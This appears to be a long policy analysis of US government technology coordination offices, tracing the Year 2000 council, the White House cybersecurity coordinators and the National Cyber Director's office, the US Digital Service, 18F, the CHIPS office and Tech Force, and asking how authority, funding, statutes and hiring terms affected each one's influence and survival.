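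GAO concluded that the government had kept many plans and processes but had not sustained "continuity of focused leadership". No official now worked full time on computer problems that affected every agency. GAO therefore suggested that Congress create a federal chief information officer. OMB opposed a new office, arguing that its deputy director for management already had the authority. GAO replied that the deputy director had limited time because the job also covered procurement, regulation and general management, and that the OMB unit under the deputy director, which would share the work, reviewed about 500 rules and several thousand requests to collect information every year.

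In December 2002, Congress required OMB to create an Office of Electronic Government, led by a full-time administrator whom the president appoints. OMB set it up in April 2003, three years after the council closed. GAO later judged this to be substantially what it had recommended in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). Unlike Koskinen, however, the administrator did not report directly to the president.

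### Was the threat exaggerated?

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had never been serious. The best evidence for this view is that Italy, Spain and Russia also had few failures, although most analysts agreed that they had spent less per person than the United States. If preparation had prevented a disaster, the least prepared countries should have suffered one.

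The Senate committee admitted being somewhat surprised and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had noticed. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites and pressed their host countries to prepare. Some operators switched to manual control or kept extra staff on hand, and others set their clocks back, which postponed the trouble. Outsiders had also known little about how much these countries depended on computers.

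These replies are plausible, but the committee put them together afterward, having spent almost two years urging people to prepare. They also partly support the skeptics, because if a late, cheap repair worked in one country, some of the early, expensive work elsewhere was probably unnecessary. The committee's own figures show one large overestimate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into equipment to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, when much of the money had already been spent, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent.

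Unrepaired computers did misread the date. By mid-February 2000, Medicare contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them from providers that had not upgraded their systems. A satellite intelligence system failed shortly after the date change, and the Pentagon did not fully restore it until January 3. A warning system for dangerous winds stopped at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. In these examples, people managed with backups or corrections. Nobody can say what would have happened if thousands of federal systems had failed in the same week, but it would likely have been much worse than the few failures that occurred, and perhaps much milder than the predicted collapse.

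This dispute affects how we judge the spending more than how we judge the method. Even if agencies spent twice what they needed to, a small office and a published scorecard got 24 of them to do tedious work on time.

### Why a temporary office suited this problem

OMB gave the most useful explanation of the success while arguing with GAO over the chief information officer. It pointed out that the Year 2000 problem was finite, had a fixed deadline, and was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. The Year 2000 problem also had not needed long-term research.

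Programmers knew exactly what was wrong before the council existed, so the council needed little technical competence of its own. A few experienced managers could run it while agency technicians and contractors did the repairs. Because the deadline was fixed, no one could postpone the work, and the staff knew when it would end. Progress was easy to count because the government had adopted a single definition of compliance for its purchases by early 1997, and a system either met it or did not. Someone could still misreport the count, but an outside reviewer could catch this by testing the system.

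Evaluators of frontier AI have no complete list of faults to check, so they could not honestly report that a model was 93 percent safe.

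## Influence over other agencies: White House cybersecurity offices since 2001

Computer security also lacks a complete list of faults, because attackers keep finding new ones, and the work has no end date. Every agency runs its own networks, and private companies run many other important ones. Since 2001 the White House has tried to coordinate the security of these networks through a special adviser, then partly through a new department, then through a coordinator on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, and finally through an office that Congress created.

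None of the White House officials in these jobs could give an agency orders. If one of them asks a department to replace an insecure email system, the department has to find the money and take people off other work, so its head considers what would follow a refusal. The refusal may come up with the president if the adviser sees him every week, but probably nothing will happen if the adviser reports to an official who reports to another official. The adviser's influence depends mostly on whose side the department expects the president to take, and a new reporting line can change that expectation even if the adviser's duties stay the same. Grotto, a former NSC senior director for cyber policy under Obama and Trump, adds in *How to Make the National Cyber Director Position Work* (2021) that regular briefings for the president give an adviser a way to make colleagues deliver what they promised.

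### A special adviser with two superiors

On October 16, 2001, five weeks after the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush signed an order creating a board of senior officials to protect critical computer systems. Its chair, Richard Clarke, was also the president's special adviser for cyberspace security.

The White House order did not change any department's existing authority. Clarke could call meetings, set the agenda and propose policies, and the board could make recommendations to OMB about agencies' budgets. Clarke reported to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser, and needed the White House chief of staff's approval to borrow staff from agencies. Department representatives chaired most of the board's ten standing committees.

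The arrangement lasted sixteen months. Clarke left early in 2003, and on February 28 Bush signed *Executive Order 13286* (Federal Register, 2003), which rewrote the earlier order and ended both the board and the adviser's post. The board's operational work went to the new Department of Homeland Security, where it joined units from the FBI, the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration. Policy coordination stayed in the White House, under a new Homeland Security Council. *Elimination of cybersecurity board concerns tech industry* (Government Executive, 2003) quoted a trade association president who could not tell who would be in charge. *Cybersecurity downgraded?* (Washington Technology, 2003) reported that others worried nobody was left in the White House to concentrate on cybersecurity.

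The move seemed reasonable, since a department has its own budget, staff and legal powers, and the board had borrowed nearly everything. But Clarke refused to run the new unit because its head would be too many layers below the secretary, according to Internet News' *U.S. Cybersecurity Chief Resigns*. The job stayed vacant all summer. Amit Yoran took it in September 2003 and resigned the following year. In 2005 GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found that the department had started work on many of its 13 cybersecurity responsibilities and had fully addressed none. The obstacles GAO listed included an unstable organization, a lack of authority and trouble with hiring. Some of the responsibilities, such as planning how to restore key functions of the internet, were hard for anyone. Still, putting the work inside a department had not given the people doing it much standing with other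 departments.

### The coordinator's post and its abolition in 2018

CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated* says Obama created the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2009, but CyberScoop dates it to the Bush administration. The coordinator worked on the NSC staff and tried to align agencies' cybersecurity efforts, including the Pentagon's offensive and defensive operations. Trump at first kept the post and appointed Rob Joyce from the National Security Agency (NSA).

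John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018. Joyce's superior, Tom Bossert, had left by Bolton's second day, and Joyce soon announced that he would return to the NSA. The press secretary said Joyce would stay as long as needed to help a replacement settle in. On May 15, the White House abolished Joyce's post instead of filling it.

Officials gave several reasons for the change. One of Bolton's aides wrote in an email that it would remove "another layer of bureaucracy". Bolton wrote that cybersecurity was already a "core function" of the NSC staff (UPI, 2018). An NSC spokesman said the staff's two senior directors for cyber policy sat near each other and could coordinate in real time, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Trump scraps cyber czar post after first appointee leaves*. Senator Mark Warner objected that the coordinator had been the only federal official responsible for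 a government-wide response.

Two people at neighboring desks can settle matters between themselves, but the coordinator's harder task was to settle matters between departments. A senior director has less rank than the coordinator did when arguing with a cabinet secretary.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2020) examined how the White House was managing the 2018 national cyber strategy. The NSC staff's 2019 plan divided the strategy into 191 activities, but 46 had no goals or timelines and 160 had no information about resources. An agency could excuse itself from reporting on an activity if it decided that the activity was ongoing and had no discrete goals, whereas in the Year 2000 effort every large agency had reported on the same measure each quarter. The NSC was supposed to keep at least a "significant interest" in 88 activities, but its staff could not explain what that meant.

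When GAO asked who had inherited the coordinator's duties, the staff named the senior director of the NSC's cyber directorate but did not describe the duties. GAO concluded that it was unclear who would hold agencies to the plan. It suggested that Congress consider creating a White House leader with enough authority, for example over budgets, to do so. The White House issued both the strategy and the plan after abolishing the coordinator's position. GAO did not compare them with a coordinator's work, so its report is not evidence that a coordinator would have produced a better plan.

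### Congress writes the job into law

By then the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to devise a new cyber strategy, had recommended a Senate-confirmed national cyber director. Senator Angus King, its co-chair, joked that this would give Congress "one throat to choke". Congress included the proposal in the annual defense bill, which became law over Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, and created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) within the Executive Office of the President.

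In *How the National Cyber Director Position Is Going to Work*, Costello and Montgomery (2021), who had both worked on the commission's staff, compared this to the 1976 law that restored the White House science office after Nixon closed it. They thought people made too much of Bolton's decision, because the job's importance had risen and fallen under several presidents and some of them had left it empty.

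Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs a technology policy group, called the law a "huge overreaction" to Bolton's decision (The Washington Times, 2021). He said Biden's transition team had asked Congress to leave the matter alone because Biden planned to appoint a deputy national security adviser for cyber. Biden made the appointment, and the White House then had two senior cyber officials with overlapping jobs. The NSC already had a formal process for coordinating agencies and a secretariat to run it. Congress gave the new director neither, and left the president to decide how the two offices would divide the work.

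The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section makes the director the president's principal adviser on coordinating cybersecurity policy. Its main provisions are as follows.

| Subject | What the director may do | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Lead the coordination of agencies' work on the national cyber strategy, assess its results and cost-effectiveness, and recommend changes in agencies' organization, staffing and spending | Agency heads may decline the recommendations |
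| Budgets | Review agencies' annual budget proposals and advise agency heads whether they fit the strategy | The director cannot change or block a proposal |
| Incidents | Lead the preparation of joint response plans and see that agencies rehearse and update them | The president approves the operational plans, and the director cannot order an agency to act on them |

The law tells the director to "ensure" that agencies respond to an attack as planned, but a later subsection leaves every department head's authority unchanged and bars the director from directing criminal or national security investigations, military operations, diplomacy or intelligence work. DeBacker (2021) concludes in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* that the director has no independent authority except to hire staff. The director may issue regulations, a power Costello and Montgomery call rare for a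 White House office, but these cannot extend the director's authority beyond what the statute gives.

On budgets, the law is arguably weaker than Bush's order of 2001. Clarke's board could send its recommendations to OMB, whereas the statute has the director advise the agencies on their own proposals. ONCD made up for this by working through OMB. One of ONCD's first deputies, Chris DeRusha, was also the federal chief information security officer at OMB (White House, *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership*, 2022). In July 2024 the heads of the two offices, Young and Coker, jointly told agencies which cybersecurity investments to put first in their next budget requests (*Administration Cybersecurity Priorities for the FY 2026 Budget*, 2024). An agency that might ignore a memo from ONCD alone would be unwise to ignore one also signed by the official who reviews its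 budget.

### Should the director have more power?

Costello and Montgomery concluded that the director would not have the powers to be effective "through legislation alone". The law assigned many duties but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president", so the director's influence would depend on the president's confidence. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, treats this as a design flaw, while Costello and Montgomery presented it as intentional and expected presidents to add powers by executive order. Their admission is still awkward, because they wanted to protect cybersecurity from changes in a president's interest and the law left the director's influence dependent on that interest.

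The argument for leaving presidents free to choose whose advice they take starts with the Constitution. DeBacker explains that the executive branch claims this freedom even when Congress has created an adviser for the subject, and that some court opinions support this view. The law does not require the president to nominate anyone when the director's post is vacant.

A president who distrusts an official will consult someone else, as Nixon did when he turned to the Pentagon about missile defense, and no statute can prevent this. Binding powers would also make it less clear who was responsible for a failure. If the director could order the Energy Department to move money from one security program to another, and attackers then got in through the program that lost money, the director and the department could each blame the other.

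The president can already strengthen the director's position by delegating presidential powers to it. The law allows this because the Senate confirms the director, but does not allow it for most White House aides. DeBacker suggests that the president could let the director issue response plans without presidential approval or require companies to report foreign cyberattacks.

I think the practical argument is stronger, but it shows only that Congress cannot create trust by law. The statute did give the office some protection. The first director, Chris Inglis, resigned in February 2023, and GAO found an acting official still in charge that July. ONCD nevertheless issued a plan that year for a new national strategy, with milestones for tracking progress, and GAO accepted it as a partial answer to its 2020 complaint. Trump's first administration had abolished the coordinator's post with little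 more than an email to staff, but in 2025 Trump nominated a new director for ONCD.

The office's record of coordinating agencies is less encouraging. Montgomery and Fixler (2025) argued that ONCD had a unique remit to prepare the government for a major cyberattack. But Mitchell (2025) reports in *National security group urges new cyber director to take charge* that they conceded the office "has not performed up to expectations", especially in making federal cyber policy coherent. Montgomery and Fixler had been leading advocates for creating the office, so they had little reason to be harsh. CSC 2.0 (2025), the commission's successor, which Montgomery directs, was more positive and credited Congress and the White House with improving collaboration between agencies. According to Frazier, the treasury secretary pushed harder than the director for action on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's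 Mythos model in 2026. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, in wording borrowed from the U.S. trade representative's statute.

### Staff, money and three directors

ONCD started slowly. The Senate confirmed Inglis in June 2021, five months after the law passed. The administration had asked for $15 million for the office's first full year, and in November Congress provided $21 million, available through September 2022. By August 2022 the office had about 55 employees and expected to have about 75 that autumn, according to GAO's *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*. The Year 2000 council had started much faster, though it needed only a handful of staff.

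The statute lets the office hire up to 75 people outside the usual civil service rules but does not limit its total size, although commentators often treated 75 as the maximum. The office may also borrow employees from other agencies for up to three years without paying for them. In June 2026 Frazier reported that Trump's budget request would keep 85 full-time employees while cutting the office's funds by $3 million. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from mid-2026, describes "a few dozen staff" and says that some who worked on AI had recently left. The two descriptions may not conflict, because a budget request counts posts whether or not they are filled.

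John Koskinen, who chaired that council, had more influence over agencies with far fewer people, so staff numbers are a poor guide to influence.

The directors' backgrounds have changed more than the size of the office. Inglis had served on the Solarium Commission. Kemba Walden, who ran the office after Inglis left, had led Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and worked at the government's cyber defense agency, according to The Cipher Brief's *The President Must Move Swiftly to Nominate New National Cyber Director*. Harry Coker, the second confirmed director, had been executive director of the NSA and spent many years at the CIA. Sean Cairncross, who took over in August 2025, had worked in political and private-sector management but had no job experience or education in cybersecurity.

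Cairncross admitted to senators that he lacked a technical background in cyber, but pointed to his experience on the "user side", at organizations that hackers had attacked. Inglis and other cybersecurity professionals endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. Frazier cites press reports that several officials and industry figures worried in 2026 that he lacked the expertise to lead on AI and cybersecurity.

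The best defense of such an appointment came before it, in 2021, when Grotto suggested that skill at managing people and politics may matter more to a White House coordinator than knowledge of the subject. Ron Klain had no significant public health experience when Obama put him in charge of the Ebola response, but he knew how to get things done in government. Jerome Jaffe, Nixon's drug policy chief, knew the subject thoroughly but struggled because he had little political experience. Grotto still wanted a cyber director with both kinds of skill.

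This defense seems right but incomplete. ONCD's director mostly has to win arguments with departments, and a political manager may be better at that than an engineer. But Klain succeeded by leading a team of experts. A director who cannot judge a technical claim needs people close by who can, so losing specialists hurts the office more under Cairncross than it would have under Coker.

### When the operating agency shrinks

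The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does much of the work that ONCD coordinates. It runs cyber defense for most civilian agencies and issues them binding directives. It also gives guidance to 16 sectors, such as energy and banking, and helps organizations that ask for it after an attack. Costello and Montgomery expected the two offices to complement each other, with ONCD's director arguing CISA's case from the White House, because CISA had the programs but struggled to persuade other departments to follow its lead.

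By mid-2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year. It had no Senate-confirmed director and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon, which recruits specialists for government and so takes a close interest in shortages. The total does not show which jobs were lost. Losing a third of the people who respond to attacks would do more immediate harm than losing a third of the administrators.

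Coordination can help when staff are scarce. GAO counted 23 federal bodies with a role in cybersecurity, and a good coordinator can stop two of them from doing the same job or find one with staff to spare. The NSA has deep technical expertise, and the FBI has cyber squads in all 56 of its field offices. But both agencies have other duties, and ONCD cannot order them to take on CISA's work.

Suppose attackers disrupt ten water systems in one night and CISA has enough responders for six. With a well-rehearsed plan, the utilities would know whom to call and CISA could more easily choose which six to help first. The other four would still have to wait or find help elsewhere. ONCD could warn the Department of Homeland Security beforehand that its budget did not fit the national strategy, but only the department, with money from Congress, could hire more responders.

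## Hiring technologists quickly: the US Digital Service, 18F and the CHIPS office

Extra money from Congress would not have given CISA more responders straight away, because the federal government hires slowly. Each hire takes an average of 106 days, according to Sitaraman and Eyre's 2023 Vanderbilt University paper on the government's shortage of AI expertise. A good engineer may well have accepted another offer by then. Agencies in a hurry use whatever exceptions to the normal hiring rules the law allows, and the exception they choose usually determines how long the engineer can stay.

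### Ways around the ordinary process

Most federal jobs belong to the competitive service, in which an agency advertises a job, then rates and ranks the applicants. Agencies can fill jobs in the excepted service without that process. Schedule A, one category of the excepted service, lets agencies appoint fellows and experienced people from industry for limited terms. Direct-hire authority keeps a job in the competitive service but lets the agency skip the rating and ranking, usually because qualified people are scarce. Agencies can also borrow people from one another or, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, from universities, state governments and some nonprofits.

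| Route | Speed | Pay limit | Longest stay | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail from another agency | Fast, because the person already works for the government | Existing federal salary | Set by agreement or by law | The person returns to the home agency |
| Schedule A term appointment | No open competition | Top of the federal pay scale | Two years, plus two more | The job ends |
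| Direct hire for a fixed term | Public notice, but no ranking | Top of the federal pay scale | At 18F, four years plus four more | The job ends |
| Exchange with a university or nonprofit | No competition, but both institutions must sign an agreement | The outside employer's salary, which can be higher | Two years, plus two more | The person returns to the outside employer |

In 2016 the top of the pay scale was $160,300. The technology team 18F had 201 employees that March and paid 27 of them at the highest step, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). An office cannot offer a raise to keep an engineer who is already at that step. Exchanges and privately funded fellowships avoid the pay limit, though they raise the conflict-of-interest question that Senator Grassley put to the White House science office. They are still in demand, and in mid-2026 Horizon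 started a "rapid response" fellowship to move AI and security specialists into federal offices.

### A failed website and two new teams

HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under the new health care law, opened on October 1, 2013 and promptly broke down. The agency in charge had spread the work across 60 contracts worth $1.7 billion, according to Sitaraman and Eyre. That winter a small team of private-sector experts helped overhaul the site, as the U.S. Digital Service's *High Priority Projects* recounts. In August 2014 the Obama administration created a permanent version of the team, the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), inside OMB. Mikey Dickerson, a Google engineer who had worked on the rescue, became its first administrator.

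The idea for 18F predated the website's failure, although 18F is often described as a product of it. The inspector general dates the first discussions to January 2013, nine months before the website opened. They involved the White House, OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies, office space and technology for other agencies. A fellowship begun in 2012 was already placing private-sector technologists in agencies for six to twelve months, and some of those fellows helped to start 18F. Some of the people were therefore in place before the website failed, as some of Eisenhower's scientists were before Sputnik. GSA launched 18F in March 2014 and named it after the street corner where GSA has its headquarters.

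USDS and 18F did similar work, but USDS had its own appropriation and could choose urgent projects, including ones at small agencies that could not have paid. 18F waited for an agency to ask for help and then charged for it. The table draws on the inspector general, Sitaraman and Eyre, and GAO's *Digital Service Programs Need to Consistently Coordinate on Developing Guidance for Agencies* (2021). The closing figure for 18F comes from Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025).

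| | USDS | 18F |
|---|---|---|
| Home | OMB | GSA |
| Money | Appropriations, plus payments from three departments from 2019 | Hourly fees from client agencies |
| Staff | 180 in April 2021, 215 in January 2022 | 33 in April 2014, 201 in March 2016, about 120 in April 2021, about 85 at closure |
| Longest stay | Four years for most | Four years at first, up to eight for many hired after 2019 |

USDS's budget fell to $7 million in fiscal year 2020. In 2021, Congress gave it $200 million in pandemic relief money, which it could use until the end of fiscal year 2024. The office planned to spend $54 million in 2022, so it was expanding with temporary funding and staff on fixed-term appointments.

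### Satisfied customers and missing measurements

GAO's *Digital Service Programs*, published in 2016, surveyed the agency managers whose projects the two teams had worked on. For 18F, 23 managers were very or moderately satisfied, three were moderately dissatisfied and five did not answer. For USDS, nine were satisfied and four did not answer. These are good results, but they don't show whether the public got a better service.

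USDS never produced much better evidence. In 2016 it was measuring progress on only one of its goals. It later told GAO that the goals were not meant to show whether it achieved its mission, and that it preferred to report on each project separately. By May 2024 OMB had told GAO twice that it would take no further action. 18F did more, and by 2020 its managers were reviewing quarterly results against targets. When the new administration examined both teams in 2025, USDS could point to well-known projects, such as the website for ordering free COVID-19 tests, but had no overall measure to defend itself with.

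The teams also had to work with the officials who already ran federal computers. By law, each large department's chief information officer must approve its technology contracts. The State Department's chief information officer reported only limited involvement with the digital service team there, according to Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016). Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama’s Tech Teams* (2016) reported that at a House hearing that June, Representative Will Hurd worried that USDS teams might "parachute into the agency", fix what they thought was wrong and leave. Dickerson answered that his teams always spoke to the chief information officer before starting.

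Hurd's concern was reasonable, because a repair lasts only if someone in the agency can maintain it. USDS closed its teams at four departments in 2016 and 2017 as projects ended. Two other teams became part of the departments they served. The Defense Department team separated from USDS in August 2019, and the Veterans Affairs team moved into the office of that department's chief technology officer in early 2020. Those moves probably did more for continuity than anything USDS could have done from the White House.

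### Why 18F lost money

GSA paid for 18F from a revolving fund, which uses fees from agencies to cover the cost of serving them. The fund held $1.29 billion in early 2016, and GSA chose it partly because it could sustain the team from one administration to the next. In return, 18F had to recover all its costs. From fiscal year 2016 its top hourly rate was $205, which had to cover the employee's time on the project and a share of 18F's other costs.

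18F fell far short of breaking even, with a cumulative loss of $31.66 million by the end of June 2016. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2016, it spent $41.33 million and earned $27.82 million, or about 67 cents for each dollar spent. The inspector general blamed optimistic forecasts, continued hiring and too many unbillable hours. Managers had projected $84 million in revenue for the full fiscal year. Employees spent 48 percent of their hours on work for paying clients, slightly below the 50 to 53 percent required by the break-even plan.

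Some of the unbilled time is hard to defend. Staff spent almost 14,000 hours on publicity and 727 hours on the team's brand, including a new logo. They also often started work before the client had signed an agreement. An 18F official said agreements took 35 to 65 days to complete and clients often needed help immediately. Paperwork therefore considerably slowed even a team created to get around slow procedures.

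GSA's leaders replied that many programs in the fund lost money at first and were expected to recover it later. In one internal email, a GSA regional administrator asked whether a further loss of $2.5 million mattered if it brought 100 more great people into government. That was a fair argument for spending public money on recruitment, but Congress had not appropriated money for that purpose, and 18F had agreed to cover its costs.

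The finances later improved. In fiscal year 2019, 18F earned $32.5 million and spent $33.1 million, covering about 98 percent of its costs, although its loss grew to $3.2 million the next year. Better management could not fix another problem with the fee model. Training, internal tools and written guides make a technical team more competent, but they look like waste in the accounts because no client has asked for them. A team under pressure to bill more hours will cut them along with less useful work, such as designing a logo.

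### How both teams survived 2017

Neither the US Digital Service nor 18F was established by statute, and 18F had many critics when Trump first took office. The inspector general had issued a report on 18F three months earlier. On February 3, 2017, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers, sent GSA a complaint about the team. GSA's investigators found no gross waste of funds or abuse of authority. The acting administrator, Timothy Horne, wrote, according to GSA, that he was looking for "the appropriate business model" and a workable plan to recover costs, but he did not propose closing 18F.

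USDS also kept operating. It told Congress in its *USDS July 2017 Impact Report* (2017) that it had hired more than 200 people since 2014.

Term appointments may have helped here. Unlike a political appointee, someone USDS hired in 2016 for two years could stay until 2018 regardless of who won the election. Government websites also still needed repair, which gave the new administration a practical reason to keep people who could do that work.

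### What happened in 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order that renamed USDS the U.S. DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. Its stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and software. The order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), moved the office out of OMB and had its administrator report to the White House chief of staff. It also required agency heads to give the office full and prompt access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. The old USDS had worked largely by agreement with agencies, so the renamed office had a much stronger claim to their cooperation.

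The US Digital Service lost many of its experienced staff within weeks in early 2025. Associates of Trump and Musk began re-interviewing employees for their own jobs. Some interviewers would not give their names and asked about political loyalty, according to the resignation letter that 21 employees signed on February 25. Those who resigned had held senior roles at companies such as Google and Amazon, according to Fortune (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025) reported that the office had already dismissed about 30 to 50 people that month. If the staff was still about as large as in 2022, the dismissals and resignations together removed between a quarter and a third of it.

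A White House spokesman, Harrison Fields, said that "leftover career bureaucrats" who did not align with the president were not welcome. The description fits poorly, because USDS had hired most of its staff for terms of at most four years. Dickerson predicted that the government would rely more on contractors while losing the ability to hold them accountable. He had founded the office and was hardly neutral, but HealthCare.gov is a good example of the problem he described.

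GSA closed 18F a few days later. Musk had already posted that the team was "deleted". At 1:01 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer and now a senior GSA official, emailed staff that 18F was "non-critical", and about 85 people received dismissal notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025). According to FedScoop, employees appear to have lost access to their government email immediately, which left them no time to hand over their work.

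Shedd cited Trump's order on reducing the workforce and GSA's instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", which GSA defined as work that merely produced a report, research, coaching or an "artifact". Some of 18F's work fits this definition, such as training employees and writing guides. But 18F had also helped the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free tax-filing website then open to taxpayers in 25 states. By its tenth anniversary, 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies.

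Federal News Network reported 18F's early losses and an inspector general's 2023 finding that the team had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a government sign-in service. It also reported that 18F had since regained some of its customers' trust.

The savings are also uncertain. Fees from client agencies had covered most of 18F's costs, so GSA itself saved mainly the rest. The clients saved their fees but had to do without the work or pay someone else to do it. Heckman (2025), in *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*, reported that 80 former employees appealed their removal in May 2025, arguing that GSA had broken the rules for layoffs.

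DOGE's temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, the date set in Trump's order. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reports that DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, well short of its original goals. The order's other provisions remained in force, so the renamed service could legally continue.

### The CHIPS office had a law and long-term money

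The Commerce Department's CHIPS program office started with much firmer support. In August 2022 Congress provided $39 billion over five years to subsidize semiconductor factories and let Commerce spend up to 2 percent of it, about $780 million, on running the program. That was many times what USDS ever had. Commerce placed the office in its standards agency and used special hiring authority to bring in people from finance and the chip industry. These hires had to judge, for example, whether a company would build a factory without a subsidy, and how large a subsidy it needed. By January 2025 the office had signed agreements worth more than $30 billion.

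In early March 2025 the office lost about 60 people, estimated at the time to be between a third and two-fifths of its staff. Around 20 had accepted an offer to resign, and Commerce dismissed about 40 recent hires who were still on probation. The dismissals were part of a government-wide campaign against probationary employees. Trump was also asking Congress to repeal the CHIPS law.

Congress did not repeal the CHIPS Act, and the signed agreements remained. At the end of March, Trump put the office under a new investment unit at Commerce and told it to negotiate better deals. The law and the multi-year funding preserved the program but gave its employees much less protection. New federal employees are usually on probation for a year or two, during which an agency can dismiss them with little process. Any office that has just hired quickly will have many people on probation, even if it has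 offered them permanent jobs.

### Tech Force rebuilds with two-year tours

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched Tech Force to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first group. Scott Kupor has since said that it has 500 engineers (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026).

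| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| April | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| November 17 | About 500 at work |

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November that the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach its goal. Reaching half the target in eleven months is slow by the program's own standard but faster than earlier efforts. 18F took almost two years to reach 201 people. In 2023 USDS, 18F and the innovation fellowship together had about 400 employees.

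In May, fewer people had started work than had been hired, which suggests that recruitment was only part of the difficulty. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that onboarding new employees still took a long time. Pete Waterman, who directs a GSA program for approving cloud services, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. GSA temporarily put him on leave afterward.

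Tech Force recruits people near the start of their careers, whereas almost 80 percent of 18F's staff in 2016 were in the two highest grades of the ordinary pay scale, which suggests years of experience. The new recruits can write software and learn quickly, but few will have managed the failure of a large system or be able to tell when a contractor's estimate is unrealistic. Comparing the 500 recruits with the number of people who left in 2025 therefore overstates how much expertise the government has regained.

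Tech Force is also less of a break with the past than its launch suggested. The Biden administration had used the same methods, including technology recruiting programs and job postings shared by several agencies (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for early-career technologists that began in 2021, is still running and graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). It started in the same GSA division as 18F. It may have survived partly because its fellows work inside the agencies they help, so there was no conspicuous central team to close.

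OPM is now extending the approach. In August 2026 it set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of the government's outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). The Pentagon has its own hiring drive under Tech Force, called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). NASA has another, and Kupor plans more for particular departments.

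### Fresh skill or institutional memory

Megan Smith, a former Google executive who was Obama's chief technology officer, argued in 2015 for short tours in government. She wanted technical people to "come for two weeks, come for two years" and move in and out of government, as in other fields, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *From the Data*. Many good engineers would refuse a permanent federal job but might accept a temporary one. People on short tours also arrive with up-to-date skills, which matters in a field that changes quickly. The Tech Transparency Project was more worried about Google's influence over large government projects, given how many of its former employees worked at USDS.

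The best evidence on the other side comes from 18F, which began moving away from two-year appointments in 2019 because replacing people took too much effort. An office of 120 people with a four-year limit must replace at least 30 of them a year, or 60 if nobody takes a second two-year term. An eight-year limit lowers the minimum to 15. Longer stays also make better use of the time people need to learn the job. If a newcomer needs six months to understand an agency's systems, a two-year tour leaves eighteen months of fully useful work, while an eight-year stay leaves seven and a half years.

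Some institutional memory survives when staff move to other government jobs. According to a wiki article copied on PrivacyTools, 85 percent of the people who left 18F in 2023 took other government technology jobs, though this is a weak source. Those people would be useful to the government as a whole but not necessarily to 18F's clients.

The events of 2025 do not settle the argument, because the administration dismissed people or drove them out before their terms expired. 18F was lost even though it had already lengthened many of its appointments, while the Digital Corps survived with its two-year fellowships. Longer terms reduce ordinary turnover, but they offer little protection against an administration that wants the staff gone.

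Short tours suit a project that has an end and an agency responsible for the result. The engineers who repaired HealthCare.gov could leave once the site worked and the agency could run it. Short tours suit continuing work much less well, particularly when its value comes from comparing results across years. An office can still use them for such work if it has enough permanent employees to train each new group and keep the records usable.

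Tech Force will soon face this problem. Nearly all of the 500 people at work in November 2026 had started since May, so their two-year appointments will end between mid-2028 and November 2028. Unless agencies extend those appointments or give them permanent jobs, most of the first group will leave before a new president takes office in January 2029.

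## What a statute protects: offices that lasted, moved or stood empty

A statute might not have saved the US Digital Service and 18F. Congress has written other technology offices into law that later stood empty, one of them for 24 years. It also wrote into law a computing research program that has run under six presidents since 1991 and that few people outside government have heard of.

### Two research offices that lasted

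The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 launched what is now the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. Congress has renewed and expanded it three times, most recently in 2017, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). (The White House science office manages the council, a committee of agency heads.) The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, began in 2001 and gained a statute in 2003. Each program has a small coordination office.

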